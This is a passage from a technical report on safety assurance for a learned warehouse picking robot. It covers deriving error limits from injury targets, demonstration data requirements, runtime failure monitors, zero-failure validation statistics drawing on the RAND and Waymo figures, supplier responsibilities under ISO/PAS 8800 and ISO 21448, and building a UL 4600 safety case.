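3. The network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m and make at most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m.
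4. Twenty data requirements follow, such as images of pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 m.
5. Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images that had played no part in training.
6. The complete brake went through 38 simulated scenarios, plus variants with random changes.

The anomaly detector cut false detections from 0.21 to 0.015 per 100 images, bringing them within the limit. But it also rejected real people, which raised misses within 50 m from 0.18% to 3.2%. Across all distances, missed images of men rose from 54 to 2,600, while those of women rose only from 74 to 87. The only man in the test images was a construction worker, and the training images contained no construction workers, so the detector probably treated his clothing as abnormal. The overall miss rate stayed well below 7% and did not reveal the sharp increase in missed images of men.

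Borg and colleagues also give two different limits for the same requirement. The written requirement allows two or more misses in five consecutive images in at most 1% of sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector on, 2.3% of sequences had such misses, which meets only the looser limit. The published material is detailed enough for an outsider to notice the discrepancy, which is a good reason to keep every step from requirement to result traceable.

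### From an injury rate to a limit on the policy

SMIRK's network performed one narrow task, whereas the picker's policy produces the whole motion. The policy's requirements have to come from the robot's acceptance criterion. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken the vehicle's criterion down into error rates for the AI component. A robot team has to derive these error rates itself.

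Suppose the team's criterion is one lost-time injury per million robot-hours, and it allots a fifth of that to the gripper closing on a hand. If one closing in ten causes such an injury, the gripper may close on a hand once in 500,000 robot-hours. If a hand enters the bin during a pick once in 1,000 robot-hours, the policy may close on it in at most 1 of 500 entries. In the invented tests, the policy closed on a brown glove in 36% of trials. If 1 hand in 36 wears a brown glove, those gloves alone would cause about 1 closing in 100 entries, five times the limit.

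The team then refines this limit into properties that a test can measure. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), which applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, lists the inputs that the specification recommends, including the functional requirements, the definition of the input space, the safety analyses and any insufficiencies found in operation. The picker's team already has most of these in its operational design domain, rulebook and list of triggering conditions.

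The limit should also apply to each common type of glove, as SMIRK's construction worker illustrates. About 1,500 trials without a wrong closing support a limit of 1 in 500 at 95% confidence, so 12 glove colours need 18,000 trials. A rig that presents a dummy hand every 30 seconds could complete these in 150 hours. The team should also limit consecutive wrong closing commands, much as SMIRK limited misses in five consecutive images, and set a maximum response time.

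### What counts as an error when many motions are correct

Testers could check SMIRK's output against a known answer. They counted a detection as correct if the predicted box and the true box around the pedestrian overlapped by at least half of their combined area. A robot's pick can't be checked this way because there is no single correct motion to compare it with.

Scoring a policy by how closely it matches its demonstrators can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose a post stands in front of the bin, and half the demonstrators pass it 8 cm to the left and half 8 cm to the right. A policy that always goes right matches half of them and differs from the others by 16 cm, so its mean squared error is 128 cm². A policy that drives straight into the post differs from all of them by 8 cm, so it has a lower error, 64 cm².

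Defining an error by its consequences is safer. A command is an output error if carrying it out breaks a safety rule in the ranked rulebook, or leaves the robot unable to reach its fallback without breaking one. Under this definition, passing the post on either side is correct, and a slow grasp is a performance problem rather than a safety error. To apply it, testers need the true positions of people and objects from a simulator or a motion-capture system, because faulty data from the policy's own cameras may have caused the error.

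Testers also have to repeat each scene, because one successful run of a *generative* policy is weak evidence that the next will succeed. These policies learn a range of valid actions and sample from it, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that this makes their behaviour more random than that of earlier policies.

### Dividing safety between the policy and simpler parts

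Clause 10 covers which technology and architecture can meet the requirements. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example with a network that estimates a car battery's charge. A simple monitor tracks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before the battery overheats. Engineers can build the monitor to a high integrity level, which would be very hard to do for the network.

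Skoglund and colleagues warn that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component, or that component keeps some safety requirements of its own. The picker's force cap meets this condition for a light carton but not for a heavy, smooth one, so the 1-in-500 limit still applies to the policy when it handles the heavy carton.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained model, while ISO 26262 still covers conventional components, even those inside the AI system. In the warehouse, the team would borrow ISO/PAS 8800 for the policy and use ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 for the force cap.

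### Requirements for demonstrations

Borg and colleagues grouped their data requirements under four properties. A demonstration is a trajectory of images, sensor readings and operator commands over time, so each property needs a new definition.

| Property | SMIRK's images | Invented requirement for the picker |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | A road seen from the car | Same arm, gripper and camera positions; the operator sees only what the robot's cameras see |
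| Complete | Pedestrians at all angles and at speeds up to 15 km/h | Hands entering at every stage of a pick; recoveries from missed grasps |
| Balanced | Ages, genders, and objects other than people | At least 500 picks with a hand in the bin; no operator supplies more than a quarter of the data |
| Accurate | Boxes at most 10% too large | Images and commands synchronised to within 20 ms; no safety rule broken |

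The operator's view matters because an operator standing beside the bin may stop for a hand that the robot's cameras can't see. The policy then learns to stop for some other detail in the image, or doesn't learn to stop at all.

Even a careful demonstrator's reaction time introduces an error into the recording. If the operator takes 0.3 s to react to a hand, the recording shows the fingers closing for another 0.3 s with the hand in view. At 100 mm/s they travel 30 mm in that time, and the policy may learn to copy the delay. To avoid this, the team could put a tracker in the glove that triggers the stop during recording.

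Operators also differ in skill, so the team should score every segment of each demonstration against the rulebook, cut out the mistakes and keep the recoveries. Suppose experts record 6,000 demonstrations, 1% of which break a safety rule, and novices record 4,000, 8% of which do. Discarding all the novices' work would remove 320 bad demonstrations and 3,680 good ones. It would also remove many recoveries, because experts rarely knock a carton over and have to pick it up again. The team should record who made each demonstration so that it can trace a bad habit to one operator.

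ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a dataset life cycle of safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. For example, verification might confirm that the dataset contains the 500 picks with a gloved hand that the specification requires. Validation might then show that the specification was incomplete because staff pull their sleeves over their gloves in winter.

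SMIRK's team kept each simulated person in only one of its datasets. A robot team should likewise reserve all data from some operators, recording sessions and glove types for testing, because a random split would put nearly identical picks in both the training and test sets.

### Stating coverage of objects, light and people

A claim that the data contain "varied lighting" can't be shown false, so it is weak evidence. Borg and colleagues instead divided each factor into ranges and reduced 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios to 25, which they say cover every pair of ranges.

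Six pedestrian appearances and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and a scenario tests only one of them. Only one pedestrian in the published list comes straight towards the car. The car hits her at almost its initial speed, but the test counts as a pass because it only required the system to start braking.

The picker's team could use these factors:

- 30 classes of carton
- 4 bands of light
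- 5 hand coverings, including none
- 6 behaviours, such as reaching in as the arm approaches, reaching in while the fingers close, and withdrawing a hand and then returning it
- 3 bin fill levels

They make 10,800 combinations, and covering every pair of values takes at least 30 × 6 = 180 scenes. Timing belongs among the behaviours because a hand already in the bin poses a different problem from one that arrives during the last 50 mm of a grasp. The robustness experiments on vision-language-action models also suggest adding the arm's starting pose.

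The coverage statement could then be "We did ten runs for every pair of ranges, between 150 and 1,000 lux." A reviewer can check this claim and see that it doesn't cover three conditions occurring together.

### A pretrained model with unknown data

None of these data requirements cover the images and text that a supplier used to train the model before the team added its demonstrations. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a study of large language models in vehicles, separates upstream assurance, which involves the model's provider, from downstream assurance in the finished system. It finds the existing measures in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models. ISO's 2024 draft devoted at most about a page to transfer learning, the reuse of a model trained for another purpose.

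A robot maker can still put several demands in the purchase contract:

- A fixed version, identified by a checksum, and notice before the supplier withdraws it.
- A list of the robot datasets and public benchmarks used in training.
- The longest response time on a named computer.
- Known failures, including those that other customers report later.

The maker then has to test what it received. Some test objects, such as gloves, should be made after training ended so that the model can't have seen them. The safety argument shouldn't rely on the unknown data being good. If the supplier may change the model without notice, the maker shouldn't use it to control motion, because after a change the test results would be for a different model.

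### Testing the policy and making the argument

SMIRK's strongest evidence was its large set of unseen images. A fixed image set can't provide the same evidence for a policy, because the policy's motion changes what its cameras see next. Replaying recordings is still an easy way to catch a closing command issued while a hand is visible. After that, the policy has to be tested in a simulator and then on a rig with a dummy hand. System tests like SMIRK's last step carry over best because they measure what the machine does.

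Skoglund and colleagues list methods that suit learned components, including statistical tests, added noise and searches that use the network's gradients to find damaging inputs. They also require evidence that virtual tests correlate with real ones. For the picker, equal failure rates would not be enough. If 5% of scenes fail in simulation and a different 5% fail on the rig, the team can't use the simulator to find out what to fix.

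Each failed test leads to the safety analysis in Clause 13, where the team looks for a cause in the requirements, the data, the model or the development process. More demonstrations might fix the brown-glove error, but they would not correct a requirement that omits bare hands.

The assurance argument then connects the results to a claim. ISO's draft includes an example argument in which the team has to justify its assumptions, inferences and evidence separately. For the claim "the policy closes on no more than 1 hand in 500", the evidence is 1,500 trials in which it never closed on a dummy hand. The argument assumes that the dummy hand looks real to the cameras, and infers that the rig results will hold in the warehouse, where the mix of gloves may differ. The assumption and the inference each need their own support, such as a comparison of dummy and real hands with the gripper's power off.

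### Monitors for unfamiliar input and impending failure

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that AMLAS focuses on assurance during development. ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause on operation, which covers technical safety measures, field data and retraining. A runtime monitor can contribute to all three. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues this for its own monitor, which logs violations so that developers can improve the model or its specification.

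Most monitors calculate a score for how abnormal the situation looks and raise an alarm above a threshold. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) writes the rule as

f(w_t) > λ

where w_t is the recent history of observations and actions, f is the score and λ is a threshold set from successful runs. SMIRK's anomaly detector worked on single images. A network compressed each image and rebuilt it, and a poor reconstruction indicated unfamiliar content. The method was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects nearer than 10 m.

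The system's response to an alarm matters as much as the score. SMIRK ignored pedestrians who looked unfamiliar, because unnecessary braking is dangerous on a road. A warehouse robot should instead slow down for anything unfamiliar.

A policy can also fail among familiar objects, so some monitors follow its progress. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, read progress from the internal activations of a vision-language-action model. For a successful demonstration of length T, they label time t with the fraction still to go, 1 − t/T, and fit a linear function that predicts it. During a run the monitor calculates

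s = predicted fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful run. A large s means the robot is behind schedule. The method needs no examples of failure and adds only 0.026 ms of computing per check.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared this detector with others on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed. The table shows the share of failures each detector caught when it raised false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

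| Detector | By a quarter of the run | By half | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 64% |
| SAFE-MLP, trained on failures | 0% | 8% | 77% |
| SAFE-LSTM, trained on failures | 11% | 37% | 72% |
| Robometer, a large video model | 1% | 8% | 33% |
| Robometer after further training | 0% | 34% | 72% |

Even the best detector missed 23% of failures, and most warnings came late. On a real arm, the progress probe scored 0.87 for stacking blocks but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The pouring score was perhaps so low because a few spilled beans barely change the image.

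Novelty is also a poor indicator of failure when the robot's tasks change, because even a successful run looks unfamiliar on a new task. Two monitors that used only images scored 0.87 and 0.88 on tasks they had been calibrated for, but about 0.66 on new ones. The progress probe's score fell only from 0.91 to 0.90.

The invented fleet makes 4.8 million picks a year. If nearly all of them succeed, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 240,000 false alarms, or three per robot-hour. If 1% of picks fail and the monitor catches 64% of those failures, almost nine in ten alarms are false. If each one stopped the robot, the unsafe restarts would add about 7,200 arm swings towards people a year, far above the criterion's limit. An alarm should therefore slow the arm or call for help before it triggers a full stop.

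Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) address the restart in *Rewind-IL*. They criticise existing monitors for overreacting to harmless changes or for stopping without a way to recover. Their system returns the robot to a checkpoint taken from its demonstrations, so the policy resumes from a familiar state. In a warehouse, the distance monitor would still have to guard the movement back to that checkpoint.

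None of this would reliably detect the brown glove. The policy mistakes it for a parcel and closes the gripper at the expected time, so a progress monitor registers a normal pick. These detectors predict whether the task will fail, and the team should use them to find problems and reduce downtime. It can't count them as protection for a hand until it has measured how many hazardous grasps they detect, and how many milliseconds before contact.

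### Guidance that is not tied to road vehicles

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, classifies AI by its role and by how far existing safety standards can deal with it.

The usage level describes the AI's role. At A1, AI makes automatic decisions within a safety-related system, as a learned hand detector does when it triggers the protective stop. At A2, it cannot make such decisions and might only supply diagnostics. Level B covers AI used only during development. At C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at D the design prevents indirect effects too. ISO relates ISO/PAS 8800 to levels A1, A2 and C.

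Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for components in technology Class I. Class II components need additional methods to achieve the required properties, and no adequate set of methods is known for Class III. A small network with a few well-understood inputs might be in Class II. A vision-language-action model with unknown training data is probably in Class III if anyone relies on it for safety.

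This gives the picker's team a strong reason to change its design. The force cap protects the hand when cartons are light, so the policy is at level C, but with heavy, smooth cartons the safety case relies on the policy not to close the gripper, which is effectively A1 with Class III technology. Excluding those cartons, or supporting them from below, returns the policy to level C and removes the hardest claim in the argument.

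TR 5469 is guidance, so nobody can claim conformity with it as they could with a standard. The follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. A maker should cite a part of TS 22440 only after ISO's catalogue lists that part as published, and should give its date. UL 3115 is an outline of investigation for AI-based products, a type of document UL uses for certification where no consensus standard exists yet. It may help a maker whose customers want a certificate, but the maker should ask the assessor which claims about the policy the certificate covers.

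For the hypothetical picker, the safety case should cite TR 5469 for the classification, because that report is not specific to vehicles and covers safety functions directly. The safety case should also say that the method for developing the policy is borrowed from ISO/PAS 8800, without claiming conformity. For the demonstrations, the team could add the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, which *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists among the general AI standards. The series can help the team define accurate data, but the team still has to decide what counts as a good pick.

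## Validating with small fleets and divided responsibility

A policy that has passed its rig tests still has to work in a real aisle. For the invented fleet, the criterion of one lost-time injury per million robot-hours led to a limit of one hazardous behaviour per 5,000 robot-hours, with clamping, striking, dropping, swinging and tipping counted together. The team now needs a validation target, which states how much testing, and with what results, it will accept as evidence that the robots stay within the limit.

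### The zero-failure rule

The simplest target is a fixed number of hours without a single hazardous behaviour. If hazardous behaviours occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The team chooses T so that a robot exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time, which corresponds to 95% confidence:

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / λ

At one hazardous behaviour per 5,000 robot-hours, T is about 15,000 hours. The 20 robots would take roughly ten weeks to log that, but a customer with three robots would need 15 months. Showing the injury rate directly would take about 3 million hours, or about 37 years for the 20 robots. Counting hazardous behaviours is 200 times faster, but the result is only as accurate as the estimates of exposure, avoidance and severity that link those behaviours to injuries.

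The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The rate stays constant. Worn gripper pads or darker winter afternoons could change it.
- The robots, their software and the site stay the same, and the test resembles later use.
- The team notices every hazardous behaviour. If it notices only half of them, it needs 30,000 hours.
- The team fixes the length of the test in advance and doesn't discard a bad week.

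A robot twice as safe as required has only a 22% chance of getting through the test's 15,000 hours without an event. To have a 90% chance, it would have to behave hazardously no more than once in 142,000 hours on average, which is 28 times better than the limit. The team could decide beforehand to tolerate one event, but the test would then take about 23,700 hours.

### From impossible mileages to a quarter's driving

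In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to automated cars. They wrote the rule as

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where n is the number of failure-free miles, C the confidence level and R the chance of completing one mile without a failure. For rare failures this gives almost the same answer as the formula above. US traffic then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a developer needed 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

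Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. At the time, Google had 55 automated cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now operates at a larger scale. It drove about 51 million of its 271.3 million driverless miles between April and June 2026. Its fleet is about 3,000 cars, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. At that quarter's pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and 8.8 billion would take more than 40 years.

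However, Waymo's total does not satisfy the zero-failure rule. An Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, mentions a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and another vehicle then struck him. Any death counts under the rule, whoever was at fault. Waymo also drove most of these miles after opening its service to the public, so those miles could not have supported the decision to release it.

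### What a trial on a real robot costs

Robot researchers count trials because each one needs someone to reset the scene and usually someone to score it. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from Toyota Research Institute, reports one of the most careful evaluations so far. The team used 1,800 real-world trials to compare policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one, and ran each policy 50 times per task and condition. Evaluators did not know which policy they were running, the order was random, and an image overlay helped them put every object back in the same place.

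Even if each trial lasted five minutes, 1,800 trials would total 150 robot-hours, or 1% of the picker's target. Fifty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%. This was enough for the researchers, who wanted to know which policy was better and deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%.

Scoring is a problem too. A separate group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of them. The invented fleet makes 900,000 picks in 15,000 hours, so the same rate of disagreement would leave about 21,000 picks in doubt. The limit for that time is only three hazardous behaviours. The warehouse team therefore needs force sensors and speed logs that flag suspicious picks automatically, so that people review only those.

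*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread policy evaluation over seven universities. Evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks, ran two anonymous policies one after the other and said which they preferred. The study collected 612 of these comparisons among seven policies. Evaluators also scored the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking, and the ranking was more accurate than one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks.

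A ranking of policies doesn't show that even the best one is safe. When two policies made equal progress, evaluators often preferred the one that acted more quickly or confidently, and that policy could be the more dangerous one near a person's hand.

### Six ways to need fewer hours

*Testing known triggers directly* saves the most time. Showing in normal operation that the robot closes on a hand no more than once per 500,000 robot-hours would take 1.5 million failure-free hours, or 19 years for the fleet. The equivalent 1,500 trials with a dummy hand take 12.5 hours on the rig. This equivalence assumes that a hand enters the bin during a pick once in 1,000 robot-hours. If staff reach in once every 100 hours, the robot closes on hands ten times as often as the team believes. Rig tests also can't reveal a trigger that nobody has thought of, so the team still needs the 15,000 hours in the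 aisle.

*Simulation* can produce millions of picks, but the number of real checks limits what the team can conclude from them. Suppose the team repeats 300 simulated successes on the rig and all of them succeed. At 95% confidence, up to 1% of the simulator's successes could still fail on the rig, which is far too many to support a claim about one pick in 300,000.

Toyota's evaluation shows how such errors arise. The TRI LBM Team expected tasks to go better in simulation, where there is less uncertainty, but two went better on the real robot. In one, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator's time limit probably cut off runs that would have succeeded. The team had not explained the result for the other, placing a kiwi. Time limits also matter for safety, because a simulator that stops early can't show what the arm would have done next.

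*Near misses* occur more often than hazardous behaviours, so testers can count them sooner. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND study, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would require only about 1 million miles. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal in driverless cars. Thomas (2016) replied that the figure holds only if the automated cars encounter the same conditions as the human drivers in the comparison, and equally often.

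For the warehouse, suppose one near miss in ten turns into hazardous behaviour. The team could then tolerate one near miss per 500 hours, and 1,500 hours without any would be enough to support that rate. The fleet would log those hours in about a week. But the ratio may differ between hazards. An arm that swings close to people will produce many near misses before it hits someone, whereas a gripper that mistakes a glove for a parcel may give no warning. A new policy can also change the ratio, so the team would have to measure it again.

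Pooling data helps small customers most. Five sites with three robots each would reach 15,000 hours in three months, instead of the 15 months one site would need. All five would need to use the same type of robot, the same policy version and the same definition of hazardous behaviour.

Pooling can also hide a site with a high rate of hazardous behaviour. Suppose the rate is one event per 20,000 hours at each of nine warehouses and one per 1,000 at a tenth. With equal hours at each, the average is about one per 6,900, which is within the limit, but the tenth site's rate is five times the limit. Rates differ between sites even for a large operator. Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The team should therefore publish the hours and events for each site along with the total.

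*Staged release* starts where fewer people are at risk. If the robots first work only at night, and someone is within reach in 2% of cases instead of 10%, the tolerated rate of hazardous behaviour rises fivefold and the first stage needs only 3,000 hours. The team can't simply carry those hours over to the day shift, because they provide little evidence of how the robots behave when people reach into their bins.

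*A narrower operational design domain* removes conditions in which the robot is likely to fail, but does not change the formula. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. A warehouse could similarly close an aisle or ban a type of carton. But the team has to avoid choosing the new limits just to exclude past failures. If three hazardous behaviours all happened below 200 lux, raising the minimum light from 150 to 200 lux would leave the existing record with no failures. The team should treat the new limit as a proposed redesign and test it with new hours of testing.

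### What a new version or a new site does to the count

Under the zero-failure rule, a new model version resets the count to zero, because the logged hours came from a policy that no longer runs. The hypothetical fleet logs about 6,700 hours a month, enough to show a rate of at most one hazardous behaviour per 2,200 hours, so it would never finish if the supplier sent an update every month. Unless the team can justify using older evidence, it can accept a new version no more than about once every ten weeks.

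Even correcting an error can create a new version of a policy. The TRI LBM Team discovered a mistake in how it had scaled its training data only after finishing the evaluations. Because the work was a research comparison, the team could report the mistake alongside the results. A warehouse team that fixed the same mistake and retrained its policy would have to test again.

Starting from zero may be too strict if the change is small and the team had good reasons to trust the old version. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, argues that the RAND study looked only at accident-free miles, although nobody would develop a car without other grounds for confidence in it. It is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to that confidence. Its author and colleagues have also worked on how to account for changes in the car or its use, but the post warns that strong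 claims are still hard to prove.

How sure a team can be after a test without hazardous events depends on how sure it was beforehand. Suppose the policy either has no serious flaw or has one that causes hazardous behaviour once per 5,000 hours. After 15,000 hours without an event, a team that was 90% sure there was no flaw can be 99.4% sure, while one that was 50% sure can be 95% sure. The team therefore has to justify its starting figure with evidence such as rig tests, an analysis of what changed and a replay of old recordings through the new version.

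Operating hours from an earlier site are evidence for a new site only under the conditions that the two share. The braking record may carry over to a building with the same floor, but the record with gloves does not carry over if the staff there wear different ones. Exposure must be measured again even if the conditions match. The integrator should compare the sites condition by condition, run the rig tests for any new condition and start with a period of restricted operation.

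### Four companies in place of one car maker

A car maker also buys components from suppliers, but it decides how they work together, sets the operational design domain and can collect data from every car. In the warehouse, four parties might divide that work:

| Party | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Policy supplier | Model, training data, updates | Who works near the robot and what they wear |
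| Robot maker | Arm, base, sensors, safety functions | The final gripper, goods and layout |
| Integrator | Gripper, layout, order software, risk assessment of the application | What was in the training data |
| Site owner | Staff, floor, lighting, gloves, working hours | Which changes could confuse the policy |

This arrangement could miss the brown glove even if no one is careless. The supplier knows that its model sometimes confuses brown leather with cardboard, but considers this a minor picking error. The integrator tests with the white gloves it finds on site. A year later, the site owner buys brown ones because they last longer.

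Dividing responsibility also makes validation harder. If the parties agree that the policy may cause only half of the tolerated hazardous behaviours, its supplier has to show a rate of one per 10,000 hours, which takes 30,000 hours of operation. The supplier may have no robots in commercial use on which to log those hours.

### The planner study as a worked case

ISO 21448 has a concept for this situation, the SOTIF-related element out of context, which is a component that a supplier develops before knowing the exact system it will go into. The supplier writes down assumptions about how others will use the component and what it must contribute to safety. It then looks for the component's insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and delivers these findings with the assumptions. The company that installs the component has to check that the assumptions are true of the whole system.

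*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) uses a trajectory planner for motorway driving as its example. The planner calculates the car's path for the next six seconds and updates it every 50 ms by solving an optimisation problem. A car maker could use it for lane centring, assisted lane changes or fully automated motorway driving.

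The study proceeds in four steps:

1. It states the assumptions. The planner receives fully accurate maps, a complete list of nearby objects and reliable predictions of their movements. It must return a drivable, collision-free path within 30 ms.
2. It uses methods listed in ISO 21448, such as analysing the operational design domain and extreme values, to find about 40 triggering conditions and 14 insufficiencies. For example, a stationary queue just beyond the six-second horizon may come into view too late for a fast car to stop.
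3. It improves the component. A backup planner with different solving software runs on a separate computer, and the operational design domain becomes narrower. The minimum temperature rises from −20 to +4 °C, the road must have a game fence, and the speed must be low enough for the car to stop within six seconds. If the road allows braking at only 3 m/s², that means about 65 km/h.
4. It passes the remaining problems to the car maker as integration requirements. The car must recognise a traffic jam in which drivers have to clear a lane for ambulances, and it needs an independent emergency planner for meeting a wrong-way driver.

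The last step shows the car maker exactly what it still has to solve, but a supplier could also use this step to make its component look safe by assuming away the difficult problems. Perfect perception is a very large assumption. Conrad and Schildbach also limit the analysis to two hazards, leave out misuse and say that a large simulation study would still have to confirm several of the triggering conditions.

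Even small errors in the wording matter once another company has to implement it. One published requirement compares the actual friction of the road with itself, where it presumably means the estimated friction. As written, any car would satisfy it. (A journal version, Schildbach and Conrad (2025), adds guidance on certification.)

One of the design changes shows why response times must be part of the handover. To prevent oscillations, the planner keeps the first 200 ms of its previous path unchanged, which delays its reactions by 200 ms. The study considers this acceptable for a car because human drivers react more slowly. If a robot's stopping function had the same delay, the separation distance for a base moving at 1.5 m/s would grow by 0.62 m, because the person and the base both keep moving.

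The method needs some changes for a learned policy. The planner receives a list of objects, so its supplier can state precisely what the list must contain. A policy that works directly from images has no such list, so its supplier has to describe acceptable images by physical conditions, such as camera position, light and types of goods. The supplier can't list every trigger either, so the number of trials behind each finding matters as much as the finding.

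### What the parties have to tell each other

For the invented warehouse, the handover should include at least the following:

- *From the policy supplier:* the assumed cameras and light, and the number of trials behind each known triggering condition, in addition to the version, response time and known failures that the purchase contract already covers.
- *From the robot maker:* stopping distances with the heaviest load, the integrity level of each safety function, and the hours logged for each software version.
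- *From the integrator:* which assumptions it checked and how, and a list of site conditions in terms the owner can use. "Tested with white and orange gloves only" is more useful than "avoid unusual inputs."
- *From the site owner:* how often people reach into bins, any planned change to gloves, packaging, lighting or layout, and all near misses.

Each item needs a named recipient who must respond. For example, if the owner reports a change of gloves, the integrator has to decide whether to order a rig test before the new gloves arrive. If the supplier doesn't pass on what its other customers report, each site may discover the problem with the brown glove only through its own accident. Sites keep reporting after release, when their reports become part of maintaining the safety case.

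### The case for shared test centres, and its limits

Much of this testing is the same for every customer. If 50 integrators each ran the 18,000 dummy-hand trials that cover 12 glove colours, they would use 7,500 hours of rig time in total. A shared centre could run the trials once in 150 hours and give everyone the results. It could also afford better dummy hands than a company with three robots, and customers could compare policies on the same tests.

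RoboArena shows that competing groups can organise something similar. Participants earn one credit for each comparison they run for others and can spend it on a comparison of their own policy. Some institutions donate evaluations for researchers who have no robot. Before a new policy joins the pool, a trained evaluator runs it in a few scenes, ready to intervene like a safety driver in a test car.

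Its limits would matter more in safety testing. Atreya and colleagues used a single type of robot, and they acknowledge that their free choice of scenes makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, as a search for triggering conditions requires. They have not studied deliberate tampering. Developers also run their policies on their own servers. This protects trade secrets, but a safety assessor could not confirm which version was tested, so a test centre would need its own fixed copy.

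Developers may also train for the test. If the centre always used the same 12 gloves, a policy could learn to recognise those and still fail with a new one. The centre would therefore have to change its test objects and keep some secret.

In *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman says there is "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety". He was speaking of AI in all kinds of machines, including humanoid robots, and called for safety engineering as well as testing. A test centre could show that the gripper closes on brown gloves, but the companies would still have to choose between a force cap, a different gripper and keeping hands out of the bin. The centre also couldn't measure how often people reach into the bins of a particular warehouse, so the integrator and the site owner would have to do that.

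## Building and maintaining a UL 4600 safety case for a robot fleet

By the time the hypothetical robots start work, four companies hold stopping distances, rig test results, operating hours and lists of assumptions about the site. A safety case combines these into one argument that an outsider can check. Most of UL 4600's method for building and judging a safety case applies to robots without change.

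### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the base stops before it reaches a person". Evidence is what the team has measured or recorded, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy* (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020) phrases the three parts as questions about what "safe" means, why the developers think the machine is safe, and where the data are.

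The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. For example, a certificate may show that the robot's laser scanner is reliable, and a test report may show that the base brakes to a stop in 0.56 m, but neither shows that the scanner detects people far enough ahead. If the scanner's field is 2.5 m long and the separation formula requires 3.33 m, the base can still hit someone.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) contrasts UL 4600 with ISO 26262. Car companies typically assess each hazard separately and consider the car safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. Under UL 4600, the developer must assess the remaining risk of the whole item, and one highly recommended prompt is to add up the risks. For example, twenty hazards that each account for a tenth of the tolerated injury rate may look acceptable individually, but their total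 is twice the limit.

The team must also decide whether the item is one robot or all 20, since UL 4600 allows either for vehicles that work together. The whole fleet is the better choice for the warehouse. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped in a group, reportedly because a concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. If the warehouse's wireless network failed, all 20 robots might stop. One stationary robot is usually harmless, but several could block a fire exit, and a safety case written for a single robot could easily miss that hazard.

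### Working through the prompts

The first edition of UL 4600 ran to 281 pages, according to Mobility Engineering, and most of them list things to consider, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. A team has to address only the prompts that matter for its machine. When it leaves one out, it should record the reason, because the reason is an assumption that may stop being true. For example, a team might leave out lightning because its robots never go outdoors, but that reason no longer holds if someone sends a robot to the loading dock.

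Before rejecting a prompt, the team should look for the general problem behind it. Warehouses have no asphalt, but they have dark objects on dark backgrounds, such as a black rubber glove in a black bin.

Underwriters Laboratories acknowledged that the first edition of UL 4600 did not separate road prompts from general ones, so a robot team has to sort them itself. The table does this for some of the main topics, using invented warehouse versions.

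| Treatment | Topic | Version for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Risk analysis, tool qualification, data integrity | The same questions, asked of the policy, simulator and demonstrations |
| Keep | Maintenance and incidents | Dirty cameras, worn finger pads, saving the logs after an injury |
| Keep | Data networks and cloud computing | Lost contact with the order software |
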